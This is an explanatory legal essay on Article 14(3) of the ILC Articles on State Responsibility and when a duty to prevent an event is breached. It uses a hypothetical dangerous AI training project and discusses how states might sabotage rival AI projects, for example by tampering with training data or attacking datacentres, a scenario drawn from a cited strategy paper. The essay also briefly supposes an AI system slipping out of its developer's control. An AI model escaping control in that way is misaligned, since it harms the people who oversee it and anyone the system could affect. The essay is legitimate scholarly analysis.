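# When a state breaches a duty to prevent: Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles and unfinished AI projects

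## State responsibility, and why the moment of breach matters

State responsibility is the branch of international law that covers how to tell when a state has broken an obligation and what the state then owes to others. The obligations come mainly from treaties and from custom, which is the practice that states follow because they regard it as law. The standard text on state responsibility is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which lawyers usually call the ILC Articles. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted the 59 articles in 2001. Article 14(3) concerns when a state breaks a duty to prevent something from happening.

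A dispute between states can depend on when a breach occurs. Suppose a company in state A is training an AI system that state B's government considers dangerous, because the company might lose control of it or A might turn it against B. The system has not harmed anyone so far. B wants to call the project unlawful now, while somebody can still stop it. A answers that nothing has happened. Both governments may have the facts right, since they disagree about what counts as a breach and when one occurs.

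### What makes an act wrongful

An internationally wrongful act is conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations, according to Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an unofficial edition of the text. The conduct can be an act, such as sending troops across a border, or an omission, such as posting no guard while a mob gathers outside a foreign embassy. Under Article 12 the origin of the obligation makes no difference, so a state can be responsible for breaching custom as well as a treaty. Article 13 adds that the obligation must already bind the state when the act occurs, so a treaty that A joins next year cannot make this year's training run unlawful.

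Article 2 does not list damage as an element of state responsibility. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that whether damage is required depends on the particular obligation, and that no general rule requires it. The Commission was answering some lawyers' argument that a state incurs no responsibility unless its conduct has also damaged another state. If a state has promised by treaty to pass a certain law by 1 January and has not done so, it is in breach on 2 January, whether or not anyone is worse off. This helps B a little, because its complaint does not fail merely for lack of damage. The complaint could still fail if the event that A had a duty to prevent has not happened, whether or not that event would cause damage.

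Lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must do, such as protect foreign embassies, refrain from force and prevent genocide. Secondary rules determine when a state has breached a primary rule and what follows. The Commission began its work on responsibility in the 1950s with primary rules about injuries to foreigners and their property. After 1963, when Roberto Ago took charge of the subject, it turned to secondary rules alone. Bodansky and Crook's *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* describes the finished text as covering when a state breaches an obligation and what the consequences are, but not defining particular obligations.

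The ILC Articles don't contain a ban on dangerous AI or a duty to license AI companies, so B has to find its primary rule elsewhere first. In the United Nations draft of the commentaries, the Commission explains that it takes the primary rules as they are at the relevant time and supplies a framework for deciding whether a state has broken them. It also leaves out how a breach affects the primary rule itself, such as whether the injured state may terminate the treaty.

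The division also matters for risky technology because a state can owe money for a lawful act. For example, a state may lawfully take property for a public purpose but must compensate the owner. The International Law Commission classes the duty to pay in such cases as a primary obligation and treats only a failure to pay as wrongful. So even if a rule made A pay for every accident on its territory, that would not show that A acted unlawfully by allowing the work that led to an accident.

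### The standing of the ILC Articles

The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The International Law Commission (2007) published them with a commentary on each article in its yearbook for 2001. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly commended them to governments' attention in resolution 56/83 and left open whether to adopt them more formally. It has since returned to the idea of a convention and postponed the decision.

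The authority of the ILC Articles therefore rests on how well they match custom, and most lawyers are fairly satisfied that they do. *State Responsibility*, a chapter in the textbook *International Law: Doctrine, Practice, and Theory*, treats them as a useful and reliable restatement of customary law and organises its whole account around them. *ILC's New Way of Codifying International Law* is more cautious. It treats Commission articles that never become a convention as non-binding restatements of practice, and leaves the reader to assess what rule they really contain. The two views are compatible, because a court will normally start from the ILC Articles, but counsel for A or B may still argue that a particular paragraph went further than the practice behind it. That argument is harder to make against Article 2, on which nearly everything else depends, than against a paragraph that courts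 have seldom had to apply.

### A company's conduct and a state's conduct

In the example a company is doing the work, and a private company's conduct is not normally the conduct of the state where it operates. The ILC Articles allow attribution in a limited number of situations, and four of them could matter for AI:

- Under Article 4, the acts of a state's own organs are its acts. This covers ministries, armed forces, legislatures and courts, and local authorities as well as central ones.
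- Under Article 5, so are the acts of a body that the law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, as long as it is acting in that capacity at the time.
- Under Article 8, so are the acts of people who are in fact following the state's instructions, or who are under its direction or control in carrying out the conduct.
- Under Article 11, a state takes on conduct that was not its own if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct.

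An ordinary AI developer fits none of these. Being registered in A, paying tax there and selling software to A's ministries would probably not change that, because none of it amounts to A directing the training run. If A's defence ministry built the system in its own laboratory, Article 4 would clearly apply. The position is less clear when a company works closely with A's government on a project that both want. B would then need evidence that A instructed the company to carry out the particular conduct or controlled it.

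B's more promising complaint is that A failed to control the company. This kind of complaint is familiar in international law. In November 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1980 that the attack itself was not Iran's act, because the militants had not been acting for Iran when they attacked. Iran had nonetheless broken its own duty to protect the embassy, because its authorities did nothing to prevent or end the attack. The Court treated the continuing occupation as an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to keep it going.

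When B frames its complaint in this way, attribution is nearly automatic. The legislators who passed no law and the regulators who made no inspection are organs of A, so their omissions are A's omissions. The whole dispute is then about the second element, which is what A had to do about the company and when its failure to do so became a breach.

### Due diligence, conduct and result

A duty to prevent harm usually requires due diligence, the care one can reasonably expect of a state against a risk it knows of or should know of. States rarely promise that no harm will ever come from their territory, since no government could keep such a promise. What is reasonable depends on the size of the danger and on what the state can do about it. Suppose A has a competent regulator, requires tests before large training runs and follows up warnings, but one company deceives the inspectors. A has probably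 shown due diligence, even if the deception leads to harm. If A instead received detailed warnings about the company for a year and never read them, it would have trouble defending itself. Pleading ignorance of their contents would not excuse it, because the standard includes what it should have known.

Due diligence is a standard of conduct and, on the usual view, not a free-standing duty. B therefore cannot rely on A's carelessness alone. B has to identify the primary rule that required A to take care and the party to whom A owed that duty.

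The standard is part of a wider distinction, found in most textbooks, between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A doctor normally owes a patient competent treatment rather than a cure, so the duty is one of conduct. A carrier who undertakes to deliver a parcel must deliver it, whatever the route, so the duty is one of result. A state that made the proper effort has complied with an obligation of conduct even if the effort failed, but effort alone does not satisfy an obligation of result.

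The distinction helps explain obligations but is less useful for classifying them. The United Nations record of the Commission's 2571st meeting contains a similar assessment, that the distinction is useful for teaching but whether it belongs in a codification is a separate question. The example given there is Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which combines both kinds of obligation in a single provision.

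Duties of prevention raise the same difficulty. They aim at a result, that some event not happen, but states usually owe reasonable care to prevent it, which sounds like a duty of conduct. Suppose that A has no oversight of AI and the company's system happens to do no harm this year. Someone who treats A's duty purely as one of conduct would say that A has already breached it, while someone who looks to the event would say that A has been careless but lucky and has not yet breached it.

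### What turns on the date

A breach creates new obligations for the state that commits it. Article 30 requires that state to end the wrongful act if it is continuing, and Article 31 requires it to make full reparation for the injury, whether material or moral. Before the breach, state A already owes state B whatever the primary rule requires, so B can remind A of its duty, protest and negotiate. But B cannot demand that A end a wrongful act or repair its effects until A has committed one.

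The date of the breach can also decide whether a court may hear the case. International courts can hear disputes between states only if those states consent, and many consent only for disputes about facts after a certain date. Suppose that A has accepted a court's jurisdiction over anything that happens from 2028 onwards, that its regulators neglected the company throughout 2027, and that the system caused serious harm abroad in 2029. If the breach took place in 2027, with the neglect, A will argue that the court lacks jurisdiction. If it took place in 2029, with the harm, that objection is much weaker. The date matters in a similar way if A joined the relevant treaty in 2028, because under Article 13 a state can breach only an obligation that binds it at the time. In a case like this one, a rule that dates the breach late would help the victim, although it seems to favour careless states.

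The moment of breach also matters for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, not involving force, by which an injured state presses a wrongdoing state to comply. For example, B could stop performing a trade agreement with A until A complies. Article 22 removes the wrongfulness of such a step, but under Article 49 a state may take it only against a state that is responsible for an internationally wrongful act. Other conditions also apply, including notice and proportionality. If B acts before A has committed a breach, B's step does not qualify as a countermeasure. Unless B has some other justification, it has broken the trade agreement and owes A cessation and reparation.

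### Sabotage before the harm

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the question practical weight in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might allow the state to dominate its rivals. They expect the rivals to sabotage the project before either happens. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and maintain that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

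The sabotage they have in mind escalates from espionage to covert interference, such as insiders tampering with training data or hackers quietly degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants, then physical strikes on datacentres (which they think are probably unnecessary), and finally wider hostilities. They also recommend ways to limit escalation, such as clearer signals between rivals and inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services.

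In this account a project becomes a target when any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk. International law contains no general permission to act on such a belief. If B wrecked a training run in A with a cyberattack, B would very likely breach obligations it owes to A and would need a justification. For measures short of force, the obvious one to try is countermeasures, which makes the date of A's breach central to the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the suggestion, from a commission of the US Congress, of a state-run "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. B could easily attribute the conduct of such a project to the United States, but would still have to show that building the system had already breached an obligation.

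If A's duty is a duty to prevent, Article 14(3) governs when A breaches it. In the text of the Centre for International Law, the breach of such a duty "occurs when the event occurs", and it lasts for as long as the event goes on and is still contrary to the duty. B would have to carry out the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe before the project is complete. But on a plain reading, A breaches the duty only when the event occurs, and by then there may be no project left to sabotage, or no safe way to sabotage it.

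## How the rule was made, and the objections to it

Article 14(3) goes back to 1978, when Roberto Ago was drafting the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility as its special rapporteur. In his seventh report (International Law Commission, 1980), he proposed a draft Article 23 on obligations to prevent a given event. Under that draft, a state breached such an obligation only if the event occurred "following a lack of prevention on the part of the State". The Commission dropped the article in 1999 but kept a companion clause on the date of the breach, which is now Article 14(3).

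### Ago's conditions for a breach

Ago had in mind obligations whose specific object is to stop events that might harm foreign states, their representatives or their nationals. Sometimes the state's own organs cause the event directly, as when an air force destroys a hospital because it took too little care in bombing something nearby. More often private people cause it and the state fails to stop them. His usual examples were an attack on an embassy and the massacre of foreigners by a mob. In such cases the state mainly owes surveillance and vigilance, as far as materially possible.

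For a breach, Ago required both the event and a lack of vigilance by state organs. A host state did not breach this kind of obligation if it left an embassy unguarded for a month and nobody attacked, or if it guarded the embassy properly but could not keep the attackers out. Ago also required a causal link between the neglect and the event. The link could be indirect, but the state's conduct had to be a *sine qua non* of the event, meaning that the event would not have happened without it. If the attackers would certainly have succeeded whatever the police did, the link was missing and the state was not in breach, even if the police had been negligent.

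The causal condition could matter a lot for a new technology. Suppose A never inspected the AI company, and the company's system then caused serious harm in B. A could reply that its inspectors would have missed the fault anyway, because nobody knew how to test for it. Ago set a high standard for such a reply, since he was thinking of an attack that would *certainly* have succeeded. But it is an obvious argument for any state whose experts understood little of the technology they were supposed to supervise.

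Ago relied on the Commission's 1973 position that the event is a condition for the breach itself, not a third element of a wrongful act alongside attribution and breach. If the event were separate from the breach, B could say that A had already broken its obligation and that only the consequences were still to come. On the view that Ago and the Commission took, B cannot say this before the event occurs, because A's neglect alone is not yet a breach.

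He confined all this to obligations whose "direct" object is to prevent an event. Other obligations require a specific step, and a state breaches them by not taking it, as when it tolerates on its territory a group that is preparing to subvert a neighbouring state.

### The evidence from practice

Ago began his review of governments' views with the conference that the League of Nations held at The Hague in 1930 to codify parts of international law. The committee preparing the conference had sent governments questions about state responsibility. It did not ask whether a state could breach a duty to prevent an event that never happened. It did ask about authorities that failed to give foreigners reasonable protection, but only where private persons had caused damage. No government objected to that framing, and Ago took their silence as agreement.

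This is weak evidence, because the committee was asking about responsibility for damage to foreigners, as the title of its volume makes clear. A government that answers a question about damage has not said that a breach requires damage. Ago was more interested in another question, about failure to exercise due diligence to protect individuals, which did not mention any act by a private person. Austria answered directly that a lack of diligence did not make the state responsible unless a private person had also injured a foreigner. Ago conceded that the other replies were less precise. But the drafters of the conference's basis for discussion also wrote of damage to a foreigner, and he thought that they must have understood the other replies to mean the same as Austria's. The conference never made a final decision on the point.

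Austria's reply supports Ago, but taken literally it requires injury, which is more than he wanted. The Commission had already decided that damage is not a general element of a wrongful act, and Ago himself told his colleagues in the 1978 debate that a state could be responsible for an attack on an ambassador who escaped unhurt. He could therefore use the reply only by treating Austria's "injury" as an example of an event. The Austrian government had no reason in 1930 to distinguish injury from event, so it may well have meant this, but that is also a reason not to rely on its exact words.

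As evidence from the courts, Ago told the International Law Commission that no state had ever asked an international tribunal to find a breach where the event had not happened, and that as far as he knew no tribunal had suggested, even in passing, that neglect alone was enough. Tribunals had had the chance to say so, for instance when they had to decide when a wrongful act took place and how long it lasted.

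He then raised the main objection to this argument himself. A state has little interest in going to court over a lapse that had no serious practical consequences. Litigation is also slow, and a government that thinks its embassy is in danger wants the problem fixed quickly, so it will normally use diplomatic channels. The lack of judgments might therefore result from the habits of litigants, which would make it very weak evidence of what the law is.

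He answered that diplomatic practice followed the same pattern. He cited complaints about attacks on the Romanian legation in Berne in 1955, the Hungarian legation there in 1958, the United States embassy in Moscow in 1964 and 1965, and the Soviet embassy in Peking in 1966, and listed several more in a footnote. He added cases of murdered envoys going back to 1923. Each time, the injured state complained after the attack and because of it.

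This deals with only half of the objection. Governments can complain quickly and easily through diplomatic channels, so the slowness of courts cannot explain why they didn't complain earlier, but their lack of interest in establishing a breach still can. A government that wants more police outside its embassy has no need to accuse its host of breaking the law, and it may get less help if it does. Ago accepted that a state might write in advance to say that the guard on its mission looked too small, but he did not count such a letter as a complaint about a wrongful act. However, a state would write such a letter if no breach had yet occurred, and a tactful state would write much the same letter if it thought one had, so these letters don't show which view of the law is right. The cases he listed cannot settle the matter either, because they all involve attacks and so don't show what governments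 do when the guard is missing and nobody attacks.

Ago also cited legal writing that supported his view, starting with his own 1939 lectures at The Hague. He found nothing useful in earlier attempts to codify state responsibility, because they did not address the conditions for each kind of breach.

The survey still has some value. If neglect alone were enough for a breach, one would expect some government to have said so, at least when its relations with the host state were already bad and it had nothing to lose. None of Ago's critics at the meetings of 10 and 11 May 1978 produced an example. Ago established that states had not claimed a breach without an event, but he went further than this evidence when he concluded that they were clearly convinced there could be none.

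### The objections of 1978

Most of the criticism came on the first day of debate and is recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1476th meeting* (1978). Paul Reuter, a French member, thought Ago had reintroduced damage as a requirement after showing that it was not an element of responsibility. He asked whether one really had to wait for a pollution disaster before calling a state that had taken no precautions responsible.

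Reuter proposed distinguishing risks by what could be known about them beforehand. If nobody can calculate a risk in advance, it can be judged only by its effects, and the duty to prevent it becomes apparent only when the damage occurs. If the risk can be defined precisely in advance, the state ought to take proportionate measures, and failing to take them is itself a breach. Reuter was also prepared to see draft Article 23 as a rule that applied unless another rule provided otherwise, though he was unsure whether Ago intended that.

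This objection would help B more than any of the others. If the company has published an assessment of what its system might do, or A's regulator has carried one out, B can argue that the risk was defined and that A had to act on it. A would answer that a list of possible dangers is not a precise definition of a risk. Reuter's test also has a drawback as a general rule, because it would impose a stricter duty on a state that studies a danger carefully than on one that avoids finding out. Asking what the state should have known could correct for that, but the test would then be less precise than it looks.

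According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1477th meeting* (1978), Ago replied the next day that two types of obligation coincide in cases of pollution. A state may have to take particular measures, such as passing legislation, and it may also have to prevent particular discharges. Draft Article 23 applied only to the duty to prevent discharges. He said that a proviso making the article a default rule would be equally true of most rules, and he hesitated to add it to this one before considering the implications.

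Ago did not take up Reuter's distinction between risks that a state can define in advance and those that it cannot. He thought everything depended on what the obligation required, so how well a state understood the danger could affect how much care it owed but not when the breach occurred. This approach is tidy and keeps the Commission out of primary rules, but it does not help with obligations that nobody has written down in detail, and a customary obligation about AI would probably be of that kind.

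Frank Njenga, from Kenya, doubted whether Ago had described even the embassy case correctly. He thought the host state was obliged to provide protection and breached that obligation when it failed to do so. He pointed out that host states usually take precautions because they accept that they owe protection in advance. If an embassy learned of a planned attack and the host did too little, one could say that the host was already in breach.

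The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 gives Njenga some support. Article 22(2) puts the receiving state under a special duty "to take all appropriate steps" to protect the premises of a mission. A reader unfamiliar with Ago's theory might well think that a state breaches this duty by not taking the steps. But Njenga then offered the Commission a redraft that kept the event requirement he had criticised. Under it, there would be a breach if there was a lack of prevention "and if the event in question occurs". He may have wanted only clearer drafting, or he may have meant to keep the protection of embassies outside the article.

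The Soviet member, Nikolai Ushakov, asked whether obligations to prevent an event were a separate category. The Commission had so far recognised obligations of means, which prescribe what a state must do, and obligations of result, which leave it to choose how to reach a given outcome. Ushakov could not think of an obligation that was neither. He said that every obligation aims to prevent some events or bring others about, so "preventing an event" did not define a distinct class. He regarded the duty to protect embassies as a simple obligation of result, and he noted that nobody could list all the events that a host state ought to prevent. Robert Quentin-Baxter, from New Zealand, came to a similar practical conclusion, that draft Article 21, on obligations of result, already covered the point and needed only a fuller commentary.

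Ago agreed with Ushakov on the classification. He told the International Law Commission that an obligation to prevent an event by means of the state's own choice was an obligation of result, because it did not bind the state to any specific course of conduct. He defended a separate article because the result was unusual. With other obligations of result, it can be hard to tell whether a state has failed or is merely late, whereas here the event itself establishes the failure. He offered to open the article with a reference to the required result, to link it to draft Article 21, and the Commission adopted a version along those lines later in 1978.

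Other members worried that the article would hold states to too strict a standard. Juan José Calle y Calle, from Peru, recalled that powerful countries had once pressed wildly exaggerated claims on Latin American states for virtually unavoidable harm to foreigners. He wanted the text to say that preventive measures need only be reasonable. Ago agreed that such obligations were not normally absolute and required only what was reasonable and possible, but he refused to say so in the article. He argued that the required degree of care varied between primary rules, that some rules might even be absolute, and that stating a limit here might lead people to think the other articles had none. He thought the Commission could mention the point in the commentary instead.

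Sompong Sucharitkul, from Thailand, probably came closest to describing the obligation as Ago had drafted it. He said that it was not exclusively one of conduct or of result, although he leaned towards result. For a breach, the state had to have done less than the obligation required, and the event had to have occurred. How much the state had to do depended on its means and on how large and imminent the danger was, so nuclear tests called for more precautions than most activities.

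Christopher Pinto, from Sri Lanka, raised a problem closer to that of the unfinished project. Suppose a state promises another state not to nationalise businesses owned by the other state's citizens, then passes a general law that permits nationalisation. The businesses are now at some risk, but the event that the state undertook to prevent has not happened. Pinto thought that the state might still be responsible. His example doesn't quite fit draft Article 23, since the state would be restraining itself rather than third parties, but it shows that members were uneasy about a rule that ignored everything before the final event.

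### The second reading

Ago left the International Law Commission soon afterwards to become a judge of the International Court of Justice, and other rapporteurs continued the work. The Commission completed a first full draft in 1996, which still included draft Article 23, and asked governments to comment by the beginning of 1998. In 1997 it appointed James Crawford, an Australian lawyer, as special rapporteur for the second reading.

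In *Second report on State responsibility*, Crawford (1999) proposed to reduce the chapter on breach considerably. He wanted to replace draft Articles 20, 21 and 23, which covered obligations of conduct, obligations of result and obligations to prevent an event, with one simpler article. The new article was in square brackets, meaning that the Commission still had to decide whether to include it. By May he favoured deleting the three articles. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999), he said the French government had made the best case for deletion, which was that the articles classified primary rules and so did not belong in a text on secondary ones. He added that no court had ever cited them, though courts occasionally mentioned the underlying distinction.

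France made this argument even though the distinction between means and result comes from the civil law tradition to which French law belongs. Awn Al-Khasawneh, a Jordanian member, explained that in civil law an obligation of means, such as a doctor's duty to a patient, is the lighter of the two. In Ago's scheme an obligation of conduct was the heavier one, because it required one specific step on the way to a result and so left the state less freedom. Most duties of prevention were obligations of conduct in the original sense, but the draft treated them as obligations of result. Pierre-Marie Dupuy, a French international lawyer, made the same criticism in the *European Journal of International Law* in 1999, arguing that Ago had borrowed the civil law distinction and reversed it.

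The criticism is right about the labels. Ago called prevention an obligation of result because the state may choose its own means, while his critics called it an obligation of means because the state owes only reasonable effort. Both descriptions fit the duty to protect an embassy, and Ago had said in 1978 that such duties were not normally absolute. But the label does affect the date of breach. A state breaches an obligation of result only when the result fails, whereas on the ordinary civil law view it breaches an obligation of means as soon as it fails to make an effort it should have made. Accepting Dupuy's terminology therefore removes one of Ago's reasons for requiring an event, but it doesn't settle whether an event is necessary.

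A significant minority of the Commission wanted to keep the distinction in some form. Bruno Simma, a German member, had said earlier in the debate that the distinction was almost commonplace in legal discourse, including between states (United Nations record of the 2571st meeting). Al-Khasawneh himself thought it might still help to determine when a breach took place. The Commission was also working on a separate text about harm across borders, which treated prevention as a matter of effort, and Crawford said the Commission could not now turn such duties into obligations of result. He said the general view was that most, but not all, obligations of prevention were obligations of means.

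The drafting committee deleted all three articles. Its chairman, Enrique Candioti of Argentina, reported in July that it had added the word "character" to the general article on breach, now Article 12, so that the commentary could explain the different kinds of obligation there. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2605th meeting* (1999), he also said that members agreed with Crawford that prevention was a form of obligation of *result*, but Crawford had said the opposite in May. Either someone misspoke or the two men were using the terms in different senses, which would be understandable because the Commission had used them in its own way for twenty years.

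The timing clause came from Article 26 of the first draft, which was separate from draft Article 23 and covered the moment and duration of a breach of this kind. Crawford had moved its content into a paragraph of draft Article 24. That paragraph had little enthusiastic support. Robert Rosenstock, from the United States, would have been content to delete everything about when a wrongful act begins and how long it lasts, and to leave those questions to the primary rules, logic and common sense. Constantin Economides, from Greece, thought the general paragraph on continuing acts might already cover the case. Crawford answered that the two paragraphs were different, because a single act could breach an obligation of prevention while the result continued. But he told the International Law Commission that he would not object if it found the timing paragraph superfluous or moved the point to the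 commentary.

The committee kept it, and it became Article 14(3) with small changes of wording. Governments seem to have said little about it. The United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2001), which covers the debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in late 2000, has entries for draft Articles 13 and 15 but none for draft Article 14. This silence may indicate acceptance, but it is weak evidence of what governments believed the law to be, because the paragraph was technical and the draft was long and controversial.

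In paragraph 14 of its 2001 commentary on Article 14, the Commission wrote that obligations of prevention are usually understood as "best efforts" obligations, which require states to take all reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee that the event will not occur. This is much closer to what Crawford had said in May 1999, whatever Candioti meant that July.

### What the timing rule keeps

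Crawford and Candioti said draft Article 23 was deleted mainly because it went into primary rules and was confusing. The deletion did not mean that the Commission rejected the idea that a duty to prevent an event is breached only if the event occurs. If the Commission had concluded that neglect alone breaches such a duty, it would have been strange to keep a clause that dates the breach from the event.

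That clause logically still contains Ago's event requirement, because if the breach of an obligation occurs when the event occurs, the state was not in breach of that obligation the day before. The International Law Commission could have chosen an earlier date. Ago had told it that even where an event is necessary, one must still decide whether the breach dates from the period of neglect or the moment of the event. When a wrongful act consists of a series of acts, the Commission dates the breach from the first act. Crawford's example was genocide, where the first killing does not establish the crime, but once the series does, the breach dates from that killing. If the Commission had treated prevention the same way, then in the earlier example, where A's regulators neglected the company in 2027 and the harm came in 2029, the breach would have begun in 2027 rather than in 2029, as it does under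 Article 14(3).

The text of Article 14(3) no longer includes Ago's other conditions, a lack of prevention and a causal link. For most duties, the "best efforts" passage rules out reading this to mean that A is in breach whenever the event occurs, however careful it had been. The passage doesn't settle causation, which now depends on the particular primary rule. A's argument that its inspectors would have missed the fault anyway might therefore succeed under some treaties but not others.

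The same passage makes the date of breach harder to explain. If A owes B its best efforts to prevent a disaster and makes none, A would normally be in breach already. On Sucharitkul's account, A owes its efforts in relation to a particular event, and breaches the obligation only when the event happens and its efforts have fallen short. This is probably the best way to reconcile the commentary with the article. But it does not show that any particular obligation has this structure, and Njenga's point about protection remains unanswered for obligations that do not.

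B's lawyers might also argue that Article 14(3) determines how long a breach lasts once an event has happened, and leaves open whether the earlier neglect was also a breach. They could cite Candioti, who told the International Law Commission that the new wording addressed only continuing breaches of obligations of prevention. This narrower reading is hard to reconcile with the words "occurs when the event occurs", at least for a duty that plainly falls within the clause.

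B would do better to argue that A's duty falls outside Article 14(3). The paragraph applies to an obligation "requiring a State to prevent a given event", but the ILC Articles do not define such an obligation. Ago's test was whether prevention was the direct object of the obligation or only an indirect effect of performing it. That test is still useful, but to apply it B must first find the treaty or custom that binds A and work out what it requires.

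## What counts as the event, and how long the breach lasts

Once B has found a primary rule that requires A to prevent an event, it has to identify exactly which event, because Article 14(3) dates the breach from when that event occurs. The event and the damage often occur together, but the event can come first, and sometimes no damage follows.

### The attack and the injury

In the International Law Commission's debate of May 1978, Paul Reuter raised the case of an ambassador whose host state fails to protect him, but who survives an attempt on his life through his own efforts. Reuter feared that the host state would avoid responsibility under draft Article 23.

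Ago agreed that the host would be responsible, and he denied that his article implied otherwise. He told the International Law Commission that the host had been obliged to prevent the attack, not merely an injury, and the attack had taken place. He blamed the confusion on the word "damage". Because such events usually hurt somebody, writers and judges had come to call the event "damage" even when it did not necessarily injure anyone.

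The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations supports Ago. Article 29 requires the receiving state to take all appropriate steps to prevent any "attack" on a diplomat's person, freedom or dignity, and the attack doesn't have to succeed. If the gunman fires and misses, or his gun jams, the event has still occurred. If the police happen to arrest him at the airport for something else, the event has not occurred, even though the ambassador's house was unguarded and he would probably have killed the ambassador. The case is harder if the gunman reaches the garden and then loses his nerve. Ago's distinction doesn't settle it, because the answer depends on what "attack" means in Article 29.

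The distinction also answers part of Reuter's question about pollution. If a state is obliged to prevent a discharge of poison, it is in breach as soon as the discharge happens, even if the poison has not yet reached anyone. It is not yet in breach when it first fails to take precautions.

### How the primary rule fixes the event

According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1513th meeting* (1978), when the Commission returned to the draft in July, Nikolai Ushakov said that a "given" event was the one that the obligation covered. Reuter suggested writing "an event" instead of "a given event", and admitted that this would be more than a drafting change. The Commission kept "given". The obligation must therefore identify at least the type of event, but it need not list particular incidents, which Ushakov had already called impossible for embassies.

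The same occurrence can therefore be an event under one rule and not under another. In May, Ushakov had used the birth of a child as an example in an argument about terminology. Ago replied that if some rule obliged people to prevent a birth, the birth would be an event under that rule, whatever legal effects it had under others. He also told the International Law Commission that the event need not happen on the state's own territory. A state might have to prevent the destruction of protected cultural property abroad, or pollution in another country.

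Under Article 22(2) of the Vienna Convention, the event to be prevented can occur before anyone enters or damages a mission. The receiving state must protect the premises against intrusion and damage, and it must also "prevent any disturbance of the peace of the mission or impairment of its dignity". If a crowd shouts outside an embassy all night and the police ignore it, the mission's peace has been disturbed and the breach is complete, even if nothing is damaged. Ago thought it obvious that such a demonstration could make the host responsible. He was perhaps too quick, since a silent vigil across the road may not disturb anything, and the host may have done all it reasonably could. But if the host has been careless and there is a real disturbance, it has breached its duty even if no one enters the premises.

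The wording of Article 22(2) may also explain part of the disagreement between Ago and Frank Njenga, who thought that a host state broke its obligation as soon as it failed to provide protection. The duty is to take appropriate steps "to protect" the premises "and to prevent" disturbances. The phrase about appropriate steps more naturally governs both verbs, but the paragraph could also be read as containing two duties, one to take protective steps and another to prevent disturbances. On that second reading, Njenga is right about the protective steps and Ago about the disturbances.

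Christopher Pinto told the International Law Commission that the "given event" in Ago's draft might not be the same as "the event in question", which the draft mentioned later. The given event was what the state had to prevent, while the event in question was what showed that it had failed, and this might be only part of the given event. Suppose a state must prevent the flooding of a valley in a neighbouring country. Water in the lowest field may be enough to prove that the dams have failed, even though the whole valley has not yet flooded.

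The version adopted in July dropped the phrase "the event in question", and Article 14(3) refers to "a given event" and then to "the event", so the mismatch is gone. How much of an event must happen before it has "occurred" is still a problem, especially for events made up of many acts, such as genocide. Pinto's own example, a law that permits nationalisation after a promise not to nationalise, raises this problem. In its 2001 commentary on Article 12, the Commission declined to give a general answer. A state breaches some obligations merely by passing an incompatible law, while for others, whether there is a breach depends on how the state applies the law, particularly if it could still apply it consistently with the obligation. B would have to read the promise closely to find out which kind it was.

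Article 14(3) works best for events with a recognisable beginning, which Pinto's other example may lack. In that example, a state has agreed to ensure that its nationals submit certain disputes to arbitration, and one of those nationals then delays the proceedings indefinitely. There may never be a day on which anyone can say that the arbitration has failed, so it is hard to tell when the event occurs.

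### Whether a risk can be the event

B would gain most if it could treat exposure to a risk as the event. It could then say that A's breach began when the dangerous situation arose, whether or not harm followed. Article 14(3) does not exclude this, since the event does not have to be harmful.

Suppose two states agree to prevent aircraft under their control from passing within five miles of each other. Two aircraft pass at two miles and land safely. The event has occurred, even though the only reason for the rule was the risk of a collision. The agreement works because it defines the event by distance, which radar can record. A court can say when the aircraft came too close and when they separated without estimating how likely a collision was.

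So the primary rule would have to make the exposure itself the event the state must prevent. The drafters' concern about the risk is not enough, since concern about some risk underlies almost every duty of prevention. The rule also needs a threshold, written or at least ascertainable, because people are constantly exposed to small risks and no state could prevent them all.

A Swiss case is a partial precedent. The canton of Solothurn sued the canton of Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory, and the Swiss Federal Court ordered the shooting to stop. It held that a canton's sovereignty also excluded encroachments that might prejudice the natural use of its territory and the free movement of its inhabitants. Aargau then planned improvements to the range, and Solothurn objected that these would not remove all danger. The court allowed shooting to resume once the improvements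 were finished, because no range in flat country could be perfectly safe and a demand for no danger at all went too far.

The case comes close to treating danger itself as the wrong. But people who cannot safely walk across a field have already lost something, so the danger had a present effect as well as a possible future one. The Swiss court was also applying law between cantons, and courts sometimes order a dangerous activity to stop to prevent a breach that has not yet happened. B could use the case to argue that a serious and present danger may be the event under some rules, but not that it is under every rule.

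If every duty of prevention worked this way, the event requirement would have no effect. An unguarded embassy is exposed to attack from the first hour, and a town below a neglected dam is at risk as soon as maintenance stops. The "event" would always coincide with the neglect, and the host state in Ago's example would be in breach even during a month when nobody came near the embassy. Article 14(3) could still determine how long the breach lasted, but "occurs when the event occurs" would only mean that the breach begins with the neglect. B therefore needs a rule that is specifically meant to prevent exposure. Likewise, to call a stage of AI development an event, B needs a rule meant to prevent that stage.

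### How long the breach lasts

Under the second half of Article 14(3), the breach lasts for as long as the event goes on and is still "not in conformity" with the obligation. Under the International Law Commission's simpler draft of July 1978, the breach occurred when the event "begins" and lasted as long as the event continued. Ago had the title changed to mention both "moment and duration" because the two sentences dealt with different things.

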